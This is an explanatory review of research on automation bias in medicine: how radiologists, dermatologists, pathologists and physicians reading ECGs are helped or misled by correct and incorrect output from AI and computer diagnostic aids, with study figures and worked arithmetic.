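A reader can look at a false mark, compare the place with the other breast and dismiss it, but nothing prompts her to question a missing mark. If she recalls a healthy woman by mistake, further tests will usually correct this within weeks, though the woman will have gone through anxiety and perhaps a biopsy. But a missed cancer may go unnoticed until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

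When software marks too much, readers also learn to rely on missing marks. In one evaluation the ImageChecker placed about two marks on each case, most of them false. Suppose a program marks 90% of mammograms with cancer and 70% of normal ones, which is roughly the ImageChecker's performance. A mark then multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, which is hardly worth acting on. The absence of marks multiplies the odds by 0.1 ÷ 0.3, which cuts them to a third. A reader who learns from experience will pay little attention to marks and a lot to their absence. Relying on missing marks is partly reasonable, as Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge, but it leaves her most prone to error when the program misses a cancer.

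A modern program's scores could have a similar effect. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram in the Nottingham study on which the AI placed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. They may have taken a low score to mean that a shadow that would have led them to recall the woman was probably harmless. If so, some of the marks counted in the study as false alarms reassured readers, which would explain why specificity rose.

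The Nottingham result applies to marks with scores, but false suggestions in other forms can do harm. The radiologists in Dratsch's study often accepted categories that were too high, and a category is harder to dismiss than a mark because it is already a conclusion.

Chen's group suggests that companies set their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but to do so without adding marks, which slow readers down. These aims conflict, because lowering the score at which the system displays a mark would leave fewer cancers unmarked but add marks to normal images. Only a more accurate system could miss fewer cancers without adding marks. Lowering the score would also make an unmarked image stronger evidence that a woman is healthy, so readers would have even more reason to relax on the few cancers that the system still missed.

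### Why screening with AI does not lose cancers overall

The best evidence from real screening suggests that AI helps programmes miss fewer cancers, although the experiments might suggest the opposite. In MASAI, the Swedish trial that supplied the earlier figures for sensitivity and specificity, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, so a missing mark could have misled them.

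If readers missed more cancers because of the AI, the rate of interval cancers should have risen. These are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. The result does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The group screened with AI also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than early-stage tumours (38 against 48).

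Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was the same in both groups. The gain in sensitivity is weaker evidence than the interval cancer rate. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With interval cancers included, the totals were about 8.0 and 6.8. Randomised groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, so the AI probably helped to find some that would otherwise have surfaced at a later screening or never caused symptoms. According to the same position paper, the extra cancers are a sign of real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

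MASAI and the Nottingham study are compatible because they measure different things. The fall from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers that the AI missed, which made up 14 of the 40 cancers in the Nottingham set but are a much smaller share of those that radiologists find in screening. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI program run on past examinations gave its highest score to 880 of the 949 cancers (92.7%) that radiologists had found at screening. Another Norwegian analysis found an equivalent figure of 87.1% for the version of the program used in MASAI. The program can still mark an examination that gets a lower score, but these figures suggest that radiologists who relied on the AI when it marked nothing could miss only around a tenth of the cancers they now find, and gains on other cancers can offset that loss.

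Those gains come from cancers that the radiologists had missed. In the same Norwegian study, the AI also gave its highest score to 122 of 305 interval cancers (40%), so it flagged many examinations that two radiologists had cleared. It scored the other 60% lower, but the radiologists had already missed those cancers without AI, so the lower scores could not have reduced detection.

Pesapane compares the Nottingham study with one that *Radiology* published a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. He argues that the human reader, not the algorithm, explains the difference between the two results. The choice of cases seems at least as important, because the Nottingham figures come from cases the AI got wrong, while an average over ordinary cases consists mostly of cases it got right.

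Radiologists also read differently in experiments than in routine screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who read a set with many cancers and no AI had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than those who had originally screened the same women. AI support then lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%, a milder version of the Nottingham pattern. Part of the loss in experiments may come from AI making unusually watchful readers less watchful. Readers in routine screening already clear about 98 in 100 healthy women, so AI has less room to reduce their watchfulness.

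MASAI cannot rule out that its radiologists overlooked some cancers because the AI had given them low scores. Any such cancers would be among the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, and the trial's design cannot separate them from cancers that no one could have seen. One way to avoid this problem is to hide the AI's output from radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, so a low score could not influence their readings. The AI acted as an independent third reader, and examinations that it scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This triple reading did better than conventional reading.

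MASAI's reassuring result also depends on the AI continuing to perform as it did in the trial. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna whose editorial accompanied the Nottingham study, warns that an update to the mammography machine or the AI could change the AI's accuracy without experienced radiologists noticing. Alberdi's readers also had difficulty noticing when the ImageChecker began to miss two cancers in three. Hall reports that Clauser recommends each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

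## Wrong classifications in pathology and dermatology, and whether experience protects

Much of the software for skin and tissue images gives an answer, such as the name of a disease or the percentage of cells in a sample that are cancerous, rather than a mark like those on a mammogram. To check the answer, a clinician has to work it out again herself, whereas she can check a mark by looking at the place it points to.

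A program of this kind also gives an answer for every case, so a clinician cannot misread a missing mark. But she may adopt a wrong answer, in whole or in part. For example, a pathologist might estimate that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, see 50% on the screen and settle on 30%. She would have rejected the program's figure but still moved towards it, which is called anchoring.

### Skin lesions

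In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler tested how much the form of an AI's output matters. They trained a neural network to sort magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, including melanoma and harmless moles. The network alone was right 80.3% of the time. They also had 302 people from 41 countries diagnose images online, first alone and then with one of several kinds of help. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners.

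When the participants saw the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Their accuracy did not improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or when the network showed them similar images with known diagnoses. With the similar images, they had to work out the answer themselves. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds on these images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and opened fewer of them as the test went on.

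Readers therefore used the network when its output answered the question they faced, but an error in such output can lead them to a wrong diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues tested this on 155 participants by altering the network's probabilities. Where the correct diagnosis had the highest probability, they switched the figures so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had it instead. The network's real output raised participants' accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points. The altered output lowered it by a median of 6.3 points, even though participants had already given their own answer.

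The researchers report that all groups were susceptible, from people with less than a year's experience to those with more than ten. But the most experienced group had only 14 participants, and each round contained only two altered images. The experiment is good evidence that wrong output can mislead experts, but weak evidence about how much less it misleads them than beginners. The randomly chosen diagnoses may also have been easier to reject than a network's own mistakes.

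Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found much less reliance. She asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15.5 years' experience, to rate 24 lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). They rated each lesion without help from the AI program, then saw its rating and could revise their own. She told them the program was 80% accurate and made it wrong on five lesions.

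The dermatologists rarely changed their answers after seeing the program's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they corrected it in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) and kept the wrong answer in the other 1,245, almost a quarter of all decisions. Wrong advice led them to abandon 82 of 569 correct first answers (14%). Their average accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

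Küper also reports that the dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice, which seems to conflict with those percentages. She measured reliance as the distance a rating moved towards the program's, divided by the distance between the two. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, since both averages round to 0.1. The counts of changed answers also depend on how she scored the ratings. Any rating from 41 to 60 counted as wrong, whether the lesion was benign or malignant. A correct rating of 65 therefore became an error if it slipped to 60, but a wrong rating of 20 had to climb to 61 to count as corrected. This meant that wrong advice could overturn an answer with a smaller shift than correct advice often needed.

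The readers in the two experiments were about equally accurate alone, and their programs were about equally good.

| | Seven diagnoses (Vienna, 302 readers) | Benign or malignant (Germany, 223 dermatologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 63.6% | 64% |
| Program alone | 80.3% | 79% |
| Readers with the program | 77.0% | 65% |
| Change in accuracy when the program was wrong | −6.3 points (median of 155 readers) | −7 points (average) |

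Wrong advice harmed both groups' performance about equally. The groups differed in how much they gained from correct advice, and the German dermatologists gained very little.

Experience could explain the difference, since the Viennese researchers also recruited trainees and general practitioners, although in Küper's study dermatologists with five years' experience or less gained no more than the others. The task probably matters too. A list of seven probabilities can bring up a diagnosis that the reader had not considered, whereas Küper's participants had only two possible answers. Her program also never looked certain, because she placed its ratings 15 to 25 points from the ends of the scale. Tschandl's participants switched more readily when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. Telling dermatologists that a program is wrong one time in five may also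 have made them more cautious. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Liver tumours and tumour-cell percentages

Wrong suggestions can also make pathologists less accurate on some cases even if their average accuracy doesn't change. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) gave 11 pathologists a program that suggested which of two liver cancers a slide showed. The program did not significantly change their average accuracy, but the odds of a correct diagnosis rose about fourfold when its suggestion was right and fell to about a quarter when it was wrong. Both effects appeared at every level of experience.

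A percentage estimate can show whether a pathologist has moved part of the way towards a program's answer, which a choice between two cancers cannot. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast and bowel tissue. Twenty-five of the experts were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They made each estimate alone, then again two weeks later with a program's figure on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

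The researchers used a real cell-counting program that they had trained on a single set of breast cancer images. It was accurate on about half the images in the experiment and often far off on the others.

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample because some genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, needs about 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist estimates that a sample is above that threshold when it is below, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient's doctors may choose the wrong treatment. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

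By this strict definition, automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the program, or 7%. In each case, the expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold, and the expert moved to the wrong side after seeing a program estimate on that side. In another 29 estimates, correct advice moved the expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The advice therefore caused slightly more errors at the threshold than it corrected, although it brought estimates closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, the average error was 13.6 percentage points for experts alone and 11.7 with the program.

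The 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that Goddard found for such changes in earlier studies. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, take this as a sign that automation bias is similar across medical fields. That is doubtful, because the rate covers all 560 estimates and so depends on how often the program was wrong. The same calculation gives only 0.2% in the PulmoFoundation trial, where the program was seldom wrong. When the program was wrong in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts must have given up more than 7% of their correct answers.

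Anchoring had a much wider effect. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the program's figure:

Final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × program's figure

This simplified version leaves out the model's constant term. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw 50% would end up at about 33%, which would move the sample from below the threshold to above it. Most shifts did not cross the threshold, so the 7% does not include them.

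Giving almost half the weight to a second opinion can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually better than either. Rosbach and colleagues note that people normally move only about 30% of the way towards advice. The experts seemed to tell good advice from bad. When the program's figure was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.74. When it was further away, they gave it a weight of 0.30, which still pulled their answers in the wrong direction.

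These weights probably overstate the program's influence. The expert's second estimate and the program's figure depend on the same cells, so an expert who ignored the program but improved on the first estimate would also appear to move towards the program's figure when it was accurate. The experiment had no second unaided round to show how much estimates change on their own. Dividing the cases by whether the program or the expert was closer to the truth makes the problem worse, because a fresh estimate tends to improve on a bad first one.

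Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, since 19 of the 38 cases occurred with the ten-second limit and 19 without it. The time limit may have made the errors larger. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but each average comes from only 19 widely varying estimates, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

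There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the program when short of time. The weight they gave its figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance also rose significantly. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, pathologists at work face a pile of specimens rather than a countdown on each one, so the experiment may not capture how they behave when tired or behind.

### What experience changes

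Experienced clinicians tend to change their minds less often after seeing a program's answer. In the Viennese study, the least experienced readers changed 26.0% of their first diagnoses, and the experts changed 14.7%. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the program) to 1 (adopting its figure). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four categories of experience, from under five years to over 15, though only two people were in the lowest category.

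Lower reliance is a real protection only if clinicians reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice. There is no sign of this in Küper's data. More experienced dermatologists trusted the program less, and their lower trust was associated with keeping more correct answers when the advice was wrong but correcting fewer wrong answers when it was right. Both effects were very small, about a tenth of a percentage point per year of experience.

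Distrust of AI does not seem to protect clinicians either. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked radiologists, and emergency and internal medicine physicians with less training in reading images, to diagnose chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, and the other physicians did not. Wrong advice still lowered diagnostic accuracy among both groups, whichever label it had.

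Some studies find that training protects. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong AI advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography study also did better than the inexperienced ones after wrong suggestions, though perhaps only because they were more skilled.

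A study of autism diagnosis seems to show a much larger difference. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave each of 21 clinicians and trainees the records of four children and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined behaviours that match the official criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right in 62.5% of decisions when the suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong. Trainees were right in 68.75% of decisions with a correct suggestion and in none with a wrong one, whereas fully trained clinicians were right in 56.25% with a correct suggestion and 66.67% with a wrong one.

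Only ten decisions involved wrong suggestions, however, and trainees made four of them. Six of the ten decisions were wrong. If training made no difference, all four trainee decisions would be among those six about 7% of the time by chance. The ten decisions also concern only two children. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's records saying that the child had autism, which was the correct answer.

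Participants were right in 66.7% of decisions without the software, more often than with a correct suggestion, which raises more doubt about the findings. It is also unclear why trained clinicians would do better with wrong suggestions than with correct ones, unless the cases differed or the result was chance. Leroy and colleagues interpret the pattern as healthy scepticism among experienced clinicians and over-reliance among trainees. The results are compatible with that view, but the study is far too small to establish it.

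However, the largest test of whether experience predicts who benefits from AI found no reliable link. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), by Yu, Moehring and colleagues, covered 140 radiologists and 15 diagnostic tasks with chest X-rays. Subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools also did not reliably predict how much a radiologist gained or lost with AI, and radiologists who performed worse alone did not consistently gain more. Errors by the AI strongly affected the results.

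These findings conflict less than they seem to. Even in the Viennese study, the correlation between experience and net gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation between readers. Yu's participants were also all radiologists, while the studies that find large differences usually compare specialists with students or general practitioners. Years in practice may be a poor guide to skill at a particular task. Working alone, Küper's dermatologists with more than five years' experience were right 64.1% of the time, and those with five years or less were right 63.5% of the time.

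Overall, experience usually lowers reliance on a program, and specialists are probably less likely than novices to be misled when it is wrong. But no group in these studies was reliably immune, and within a specialty, years of practice are a poor predictor of who will be misled.

A clinician's confidence may be a more useful guide than experience if she judges it before seeing the program's answer. Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points from the network when unsure and nothing when confident, because their confident answers were usually right already. The researchers suggest that a confident expert should ignore the network or not consult it. The least experienced readers tended to defer to the network even when confident.

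Confidence after seeing the output is a worse guide. Rosbach's experts felt more confident with the program than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Leroy's participants were about equally confident whether the software was right or wrong.

### Why beginners can gain and lose the most

Studies of skin cancer diagnosis mostly agree that less skilled clinicians gain the most from AI. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found the smallest improvement among dermatologists and the largest among non-dermatologists, including primary care providers. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians diagnosed lesions with and without a program called PanDerm. Accuracy rose by 17% for the least competent group, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent. With PanDerm,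 the clinicians averaged 80% accuracy, about the same as PanDerm alone (81%).

*How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% but lowered their specificity by 6.3%, so they wrongly suspected cancer more often. Expert dermatologists' sensitivity rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%, and their specificity did not fall.

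Some simple arithmetic shows why beginners gain so much. If a clinician switches to the program's answer in a fixed share of the cases where they disagree, then:

Gain when the program is right = share of cases she gets wrong alone × how often she switches

Loss when the program is wrong = share of cases she gets right alone × how often she switches

In a hypothetical example, a beginner working alone is right in 50% of cases and switches to the program's answer in 60% of disagreements, while an expert is right in 80% and switches in 30%. When the program is right, the beginner's accuracy rises by 30 percentage points and the expert's by 6. When it is wrong, the beginner's accuracy falls by 30 points and the expert's by 24.

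The beginner gains more from correct advice because she has more errors to correct and accepts more corrections. She has fewer correct answers to lose, so she loses more from wrong advice only because she switches her answer so often. If the expert switched as often, she would lose 48 points from wrong advice.

Who benefits overall then depends on the program's error rate. If the hypothetical program is wrong in 10% of cases, the beginner's accuracy rises by 24 points and the expert's by 3, compared with working alone. If it is wrong in 30%, the beginner's accuracy still rises by 12 points, but the expert's falls by 3.

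The example assumes that clinicians switch as readily to wrong answers as to right ones, and that the program's errors occur in cases of average difficulty. Experts can often see why a wrong answer is wrong, so they should lose less than the example suggests. Beginners depend much more on the program being right because they often cannot see why an answer is wrong.

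## Computer readings of electrocardiograms that physicians fail to correct

A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) uses electrodes on the chest, arms and legs to draw 12 traces, called leads, that show the same heartbeats from different angles. Each normal beat begins with a small bump, the P wave, as the electrical signal crosses the upper chambers (the atria), followed by a tall spike as it reaches the lower ones. Doctors use the tracing to look for abnormal rhythms, faults in how the signal travels through the heart and signs that the heart muscle is short of blood.

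Most ECG machines print a diagnosis at the top of the tracing, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "inferior infarct". Traditional programs measure the heart rate, the height of the waves and the intervals between them, and compare the results with fixed thresholds. Emergency Medicine Cases notes that these programs label abnormal measurements without considering the patient or earlier tracings.

Computer reading of electrocardiograms (ECGs) is the oldest kind of automated diagnosis in routine medical use. According to GE Healthcare's *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm*, researchers learned to digitise the ECG signal in the 1950s and soon began writing programs to interpret it. Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues cite an estimate that computers processed about 15% of the roughly 100 million ECGs recorded in the United States in 1983. Computers there now interpret more than 100 million a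 year, according to GE Healthcare, which makes ECG machines. ECGpedia's *Accuracy of Computer Interpretation* quotes a recommendation from American cardiology societies that a physician check every computer reading. Hospitals often store the computer's diagnosis along with the physician's final one, so researchers can have experts reread the tracings years later and count the errors that physicians let through.

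### Residents and trainees with a wrong printout

The earliest studies were experiments, the best known of which is *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003), a randomised trial in which 30 internal-medicine residents read 23 ECGs. According to *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019), each resident read one of two equally difficult sets of ECGs with the computer's interpretation and the other set without it, and two cardiologists decided which of the computer's interpretations were right.

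| Computer's interpretation | Residents correct without seeing it | Residents correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 68% |
| Wrong | 57% | 48% |

Correct computer interpretations therefore raised residents' accuracy by 15 percentage points, and incorrect ones lowered it by 9. On these figures, the printout would raise residents' average accuracy as long as the computer misread fewer than about six in ten tracings. The 9-point loss is only a rough estimate because there were so few residents and tracings.

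The residents were also wrong almost half the time on their own, which is typical. In a review of 78 studies summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, average accuracy was 56% among residents, 69% among practising physicians and 75% among cardiologists and cardiology trainees. Even readers uninfluenced by the printout would miss many of its errors because they could not recognise them.

An earlier experiment by Hillson and colleagues (1995), which Lindow and colleagues also describe, found that printed computer interpretations made primary care physicians more accurate and 25% faster on simulated cases. But two of the tracings came with a wrong rhythm diagnosis, and only 24% of the physicians corrected the error on one and 10% on the other.

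In the largest experiment, reported in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues asked 15 cardiology trainees and 15 trainees from other specialties at a Czech hospital to read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals. Half of the trainees read the tracings first with no diagnosis and then with a single proposed diagnosis for each, and the other half did these two rounds in reverse order. The proposed diagnosis was deliberately wrong on half of the tracings. In the last round, each tracing came with four proposals, one of them correct.

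*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) analyses what appear to be the same 9,000 readings. It reports that when the proposed diagnosis was wrong, accuracy dropped by 43.2% among cardiology trainees and 58.95% among the others. These drops are much larger than Tsai's, probably because they are measured from accuracy with a correct diagnosis rather than from unaided accuracy.

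The odds ratios that Novotny and colleagues calculated support this interpretation. The odds of a correct answer were 1.4 times as high with no proposal as with a wrong one, and 10.9 times as high with a correct proposal as with a wrong one. By these ratios, a trainee who reads half of the tracings correctly alone would read about 42% correctly with a wrong proposal and 89% with a correct one. The fall from 89% to 42% is about half, close to what Bond and colleagues report. The fall from 50% to 42% is only 8 points, about the same as in Tsai's trial. This calculation is rough, partly because the model also adjusts for the trainees' confidence, which the proposals affected.

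Cardiology trainees accepted 30.7% of the wrong proposals and the other trainees accepted 42.3%. Bond and colleagues conclude that automation bias is stronger in less expert physicians, but with 15 people in each group this difference could be due to chance.

Wrong proposals also made the trainees' confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. With no proposal, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was already weak, at 0.21 among both the cardiology trainees and the others. With a wrong proposal, it fell to 0.12 among cardiology trainees and 0.15 among the others. Trainees who rejected a wrong proposal and gave the right answer were slightly less confident than those who agreed with a correct one (7.76 against 8.40 out of 10 among cardiology trainees).

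The trainees did much better with four proposals than with none, and Novotny and colleagues suggest that machines should print several diagnoses to counter anchoring. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the correct answer was always on the list, which no real program can guarantee, and the trainees were reading each tracing for the third time.

A wrong computer interpretation may affect treatment even when it does not make physicians read the ECG less accurately. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents a short case description and an ECG, and asked them to interpret the tracing and choose a treatment. Residents who saw a wrong printed interpretation read the ECG about as well as those who did not, but 30% of them chose more aggressive treatment, compared with 10% of the others.

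### Patients treated for a rhythm they did not have

Reader studies record physicians' errors but not the effects on patients, because no one is treated based on the readings. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, used patients' medical records to trace those effects. In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of beating regularly, which raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which slow clotting but can cause serious bleeding. A patient who is given them without having the condition takes on that risk for no benefit.

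Bogun and colleagues reviewed 2,298 ECGs that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation, from 1,085 patients. The computer was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients (35%). In 92 of these 382 patients (24%), the physician who ordered the ECG did not correct the diagnosis. Ninety of them had unnecessary further tests, 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation, and 39 started inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm.

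Physicians caught about three-quarters of the errors. Of the 92 patients whose misread ECGs they did not correct, nearly all had unnecessary tests, and four in ten received treatment for a condition that the ECG did not show.

In a similar study in Swedish primary care, Lindow and colleagues examined every first ECG from the first half of 2016 that the software had read as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm that doctors treat with the same anticoagulants.

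| | Hospital (Bogun and colleagues) | Primary care (Lindow and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the printed diagnosis | 1,085 | 988 |
| Patients for whom it was wrong | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Wrong diagnoses that the physician left in place | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of 77 with a recorded reading (47%) |
| Uncorrected errors per 1,000 patients with the printed diagnosis | 85 | at least 36 |
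| Patients who started inappropriate drug treatment | 39 | at least 12 |

The Swedish software was wrong much less often than the software in Bogun's study, though Bogun's patients could have several ECGs each and so had more chances of a false reading. The Swedish physicians failed to correct about twice the share of errors. Lindow and colleagues attribute this to primary care requiring such broad knowledge that physicians have little room to develop expertise in ECGs. In all nine cases where physicians asked a cardiologist for a second opinion, the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis. Lindow and colleagues also cite a hospital study by Bae and colleagues in which physicians corrected 85% of false diagnoses.

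Many of these patients had no symptoms suggesting a rhythm problem. About half had come for a routine appointment, such as one for high blood pressure or diabetes, and only 3% had come because of palpitations. The physician could have treated the lack of symptoms as a reason to doubt the printout.

None of the 12 Swedish patients who wrongly started anticoagulants had a major bleed, according to their records, and five later received a correct diagnosis. The absence of major bleeds is only slightly reassuring, because less than one would be expected among 12 patients taking these drugs for a year. Lindow and colleagues put the rate at 2.9 to 4.3 per 100 patients a year. Both studies give clearer evidence of unnecessary exposure to risk than of injury.

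Clinic records like these also can't show how many of the uncorrected errors were due to automation bias. An irregular heartbeat with extra beats, the most common cause of the false diagnoses in Sweden, can look like atrial fibrillation to a physician reading without the computer, and some physicians may not have looked at the tracing at all.

Neither clinical study could find omission errors, because the researchers selected only ECGs on which the computer had printed the diagnosis. A Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (2021) reports that software over-diagnoses more often than it under-diagnoses. But the document also describes atrial fibrillation that the software labeled a normal rhythm and that went untreated for years.

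### What the software gets wrong

The Swedish program was wrong on 34% of the tracings it labelled as atrial flutter and 7% of those it labelled as atrial fibrillation. Movement can cause such errors, as in one patient whose moving left leg produced ripples that the program classified as flutter waves.

Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, looked at a wider range of diagnoses by comparing the printed and final reports of 159,630 ECGs from one American medical centre between 2011 and 2023. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. They deleted 44.6% of the software's statements of "anterior infarct" (heart attack damage at the front of the heart), 32.0% of those of "inferior infarct" (damage at the lower part) and 58.2% of those about pacemakers. They also added findings that the software had left out, most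 often a prolonged QT interval, which they added to 5.6% of the reports that lacked it. A prolonged QT interval means that the lower chambers take too long to recover after each beat, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm.

Computer readings of ECGs can miss heart attacks and poor blood supply to the heart, and can also report them falsely. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of 526 patients, found that about 39% of the automatic readings were wrong and that the software made both kinds of error about poor blood supply. Chiu and colleagues cite a study in which a commercial program identified only 63% of heart attacks of the type that shows most clearly on an ECG.

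These percentages are not comparable because Lindow and colleagues checked a single group of diagnoses, Kraik and colleagues judged the whole reading, and Chiu and colleagues counted any change of wording, including changes that may have been stylistic.

### Whether newer AI has changed the error rate

Newer programs use deep learning, which learns patterns from large collections of tracings instead of applying fixed thresholds. They usually do better than people in direct comparisons. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* (2025), an app correctly identified all eight types of ECG in the test, while 88.2% of healthcare professionals recognised the normal ECG and 38.2% recognised a blockage of the left main coronary artery. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*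 (2026) found that AI missed fewer blocked arteries than interventional cardiologists did on a small set of difficult tracings. The cardiologists did not know the patients' symptoms, which they would normally consider.

These results suggest that deep learning will reduce errors, but a test on eight types of tracing is a weak guide to the error rate in an ordinary clinic, where most patients have a normal heart and some recordings are poor. *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (2026), an interview study, argues that overall accuracy is not enough and that evaluations should include uncommon conditions, misplaced electrodes and the tests and referrals that follow. The closest evidence from practice is research that Chiu and colleagues cite, in which physicians made fewer major edits to AI-generated reports than to those from standard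 commercial software.

If physicians edit fewer computer readings, the software may be making fewer errors or the physicians may be checking less carefully. At the American centre, the share of reports that physicians changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, as newer versions of the traditional software replaced older ones. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the software improved, which is plausible. But the share did not fall steadily, and it peaked at 47.6% in 2015–16. It also varied with experience. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. A change in which physicians read the electrocardiograms could therefore have affected the overall share. No one read the unchanged reports again, so some may contain errors that the physician missed.

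The number of edits physicians make can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 tracings and physicians leave 24% of them in place, as in Bogun's study. They correct 76 errors and miss 24. A better program makes only 50 errors in the same tracings, but physicians leave 47% in place, as in Lindow's study. They correct about 26 and miss about 24. Edits fall by about two-thirds, but about as many patients leave with a wrong diagnosis. Researchers can detect the missed errors only by having experts read a sample of the reports that physicians left unchanged.

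## Wrong written advice from prescribing software and language models

Written advice usually takes more work to check than a mark on an image. If prescribing software warns that a medicine is unsafe for a patient, the doctor has to look up the medicine and compare the entry with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. If a language model suggests a diagnosis, the doctor may have to question the patient again or order a test to rule it out.

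Checking for a missing warning is even harder than checking an alert, because the doctor has to look up every medicine on the list instead of one.

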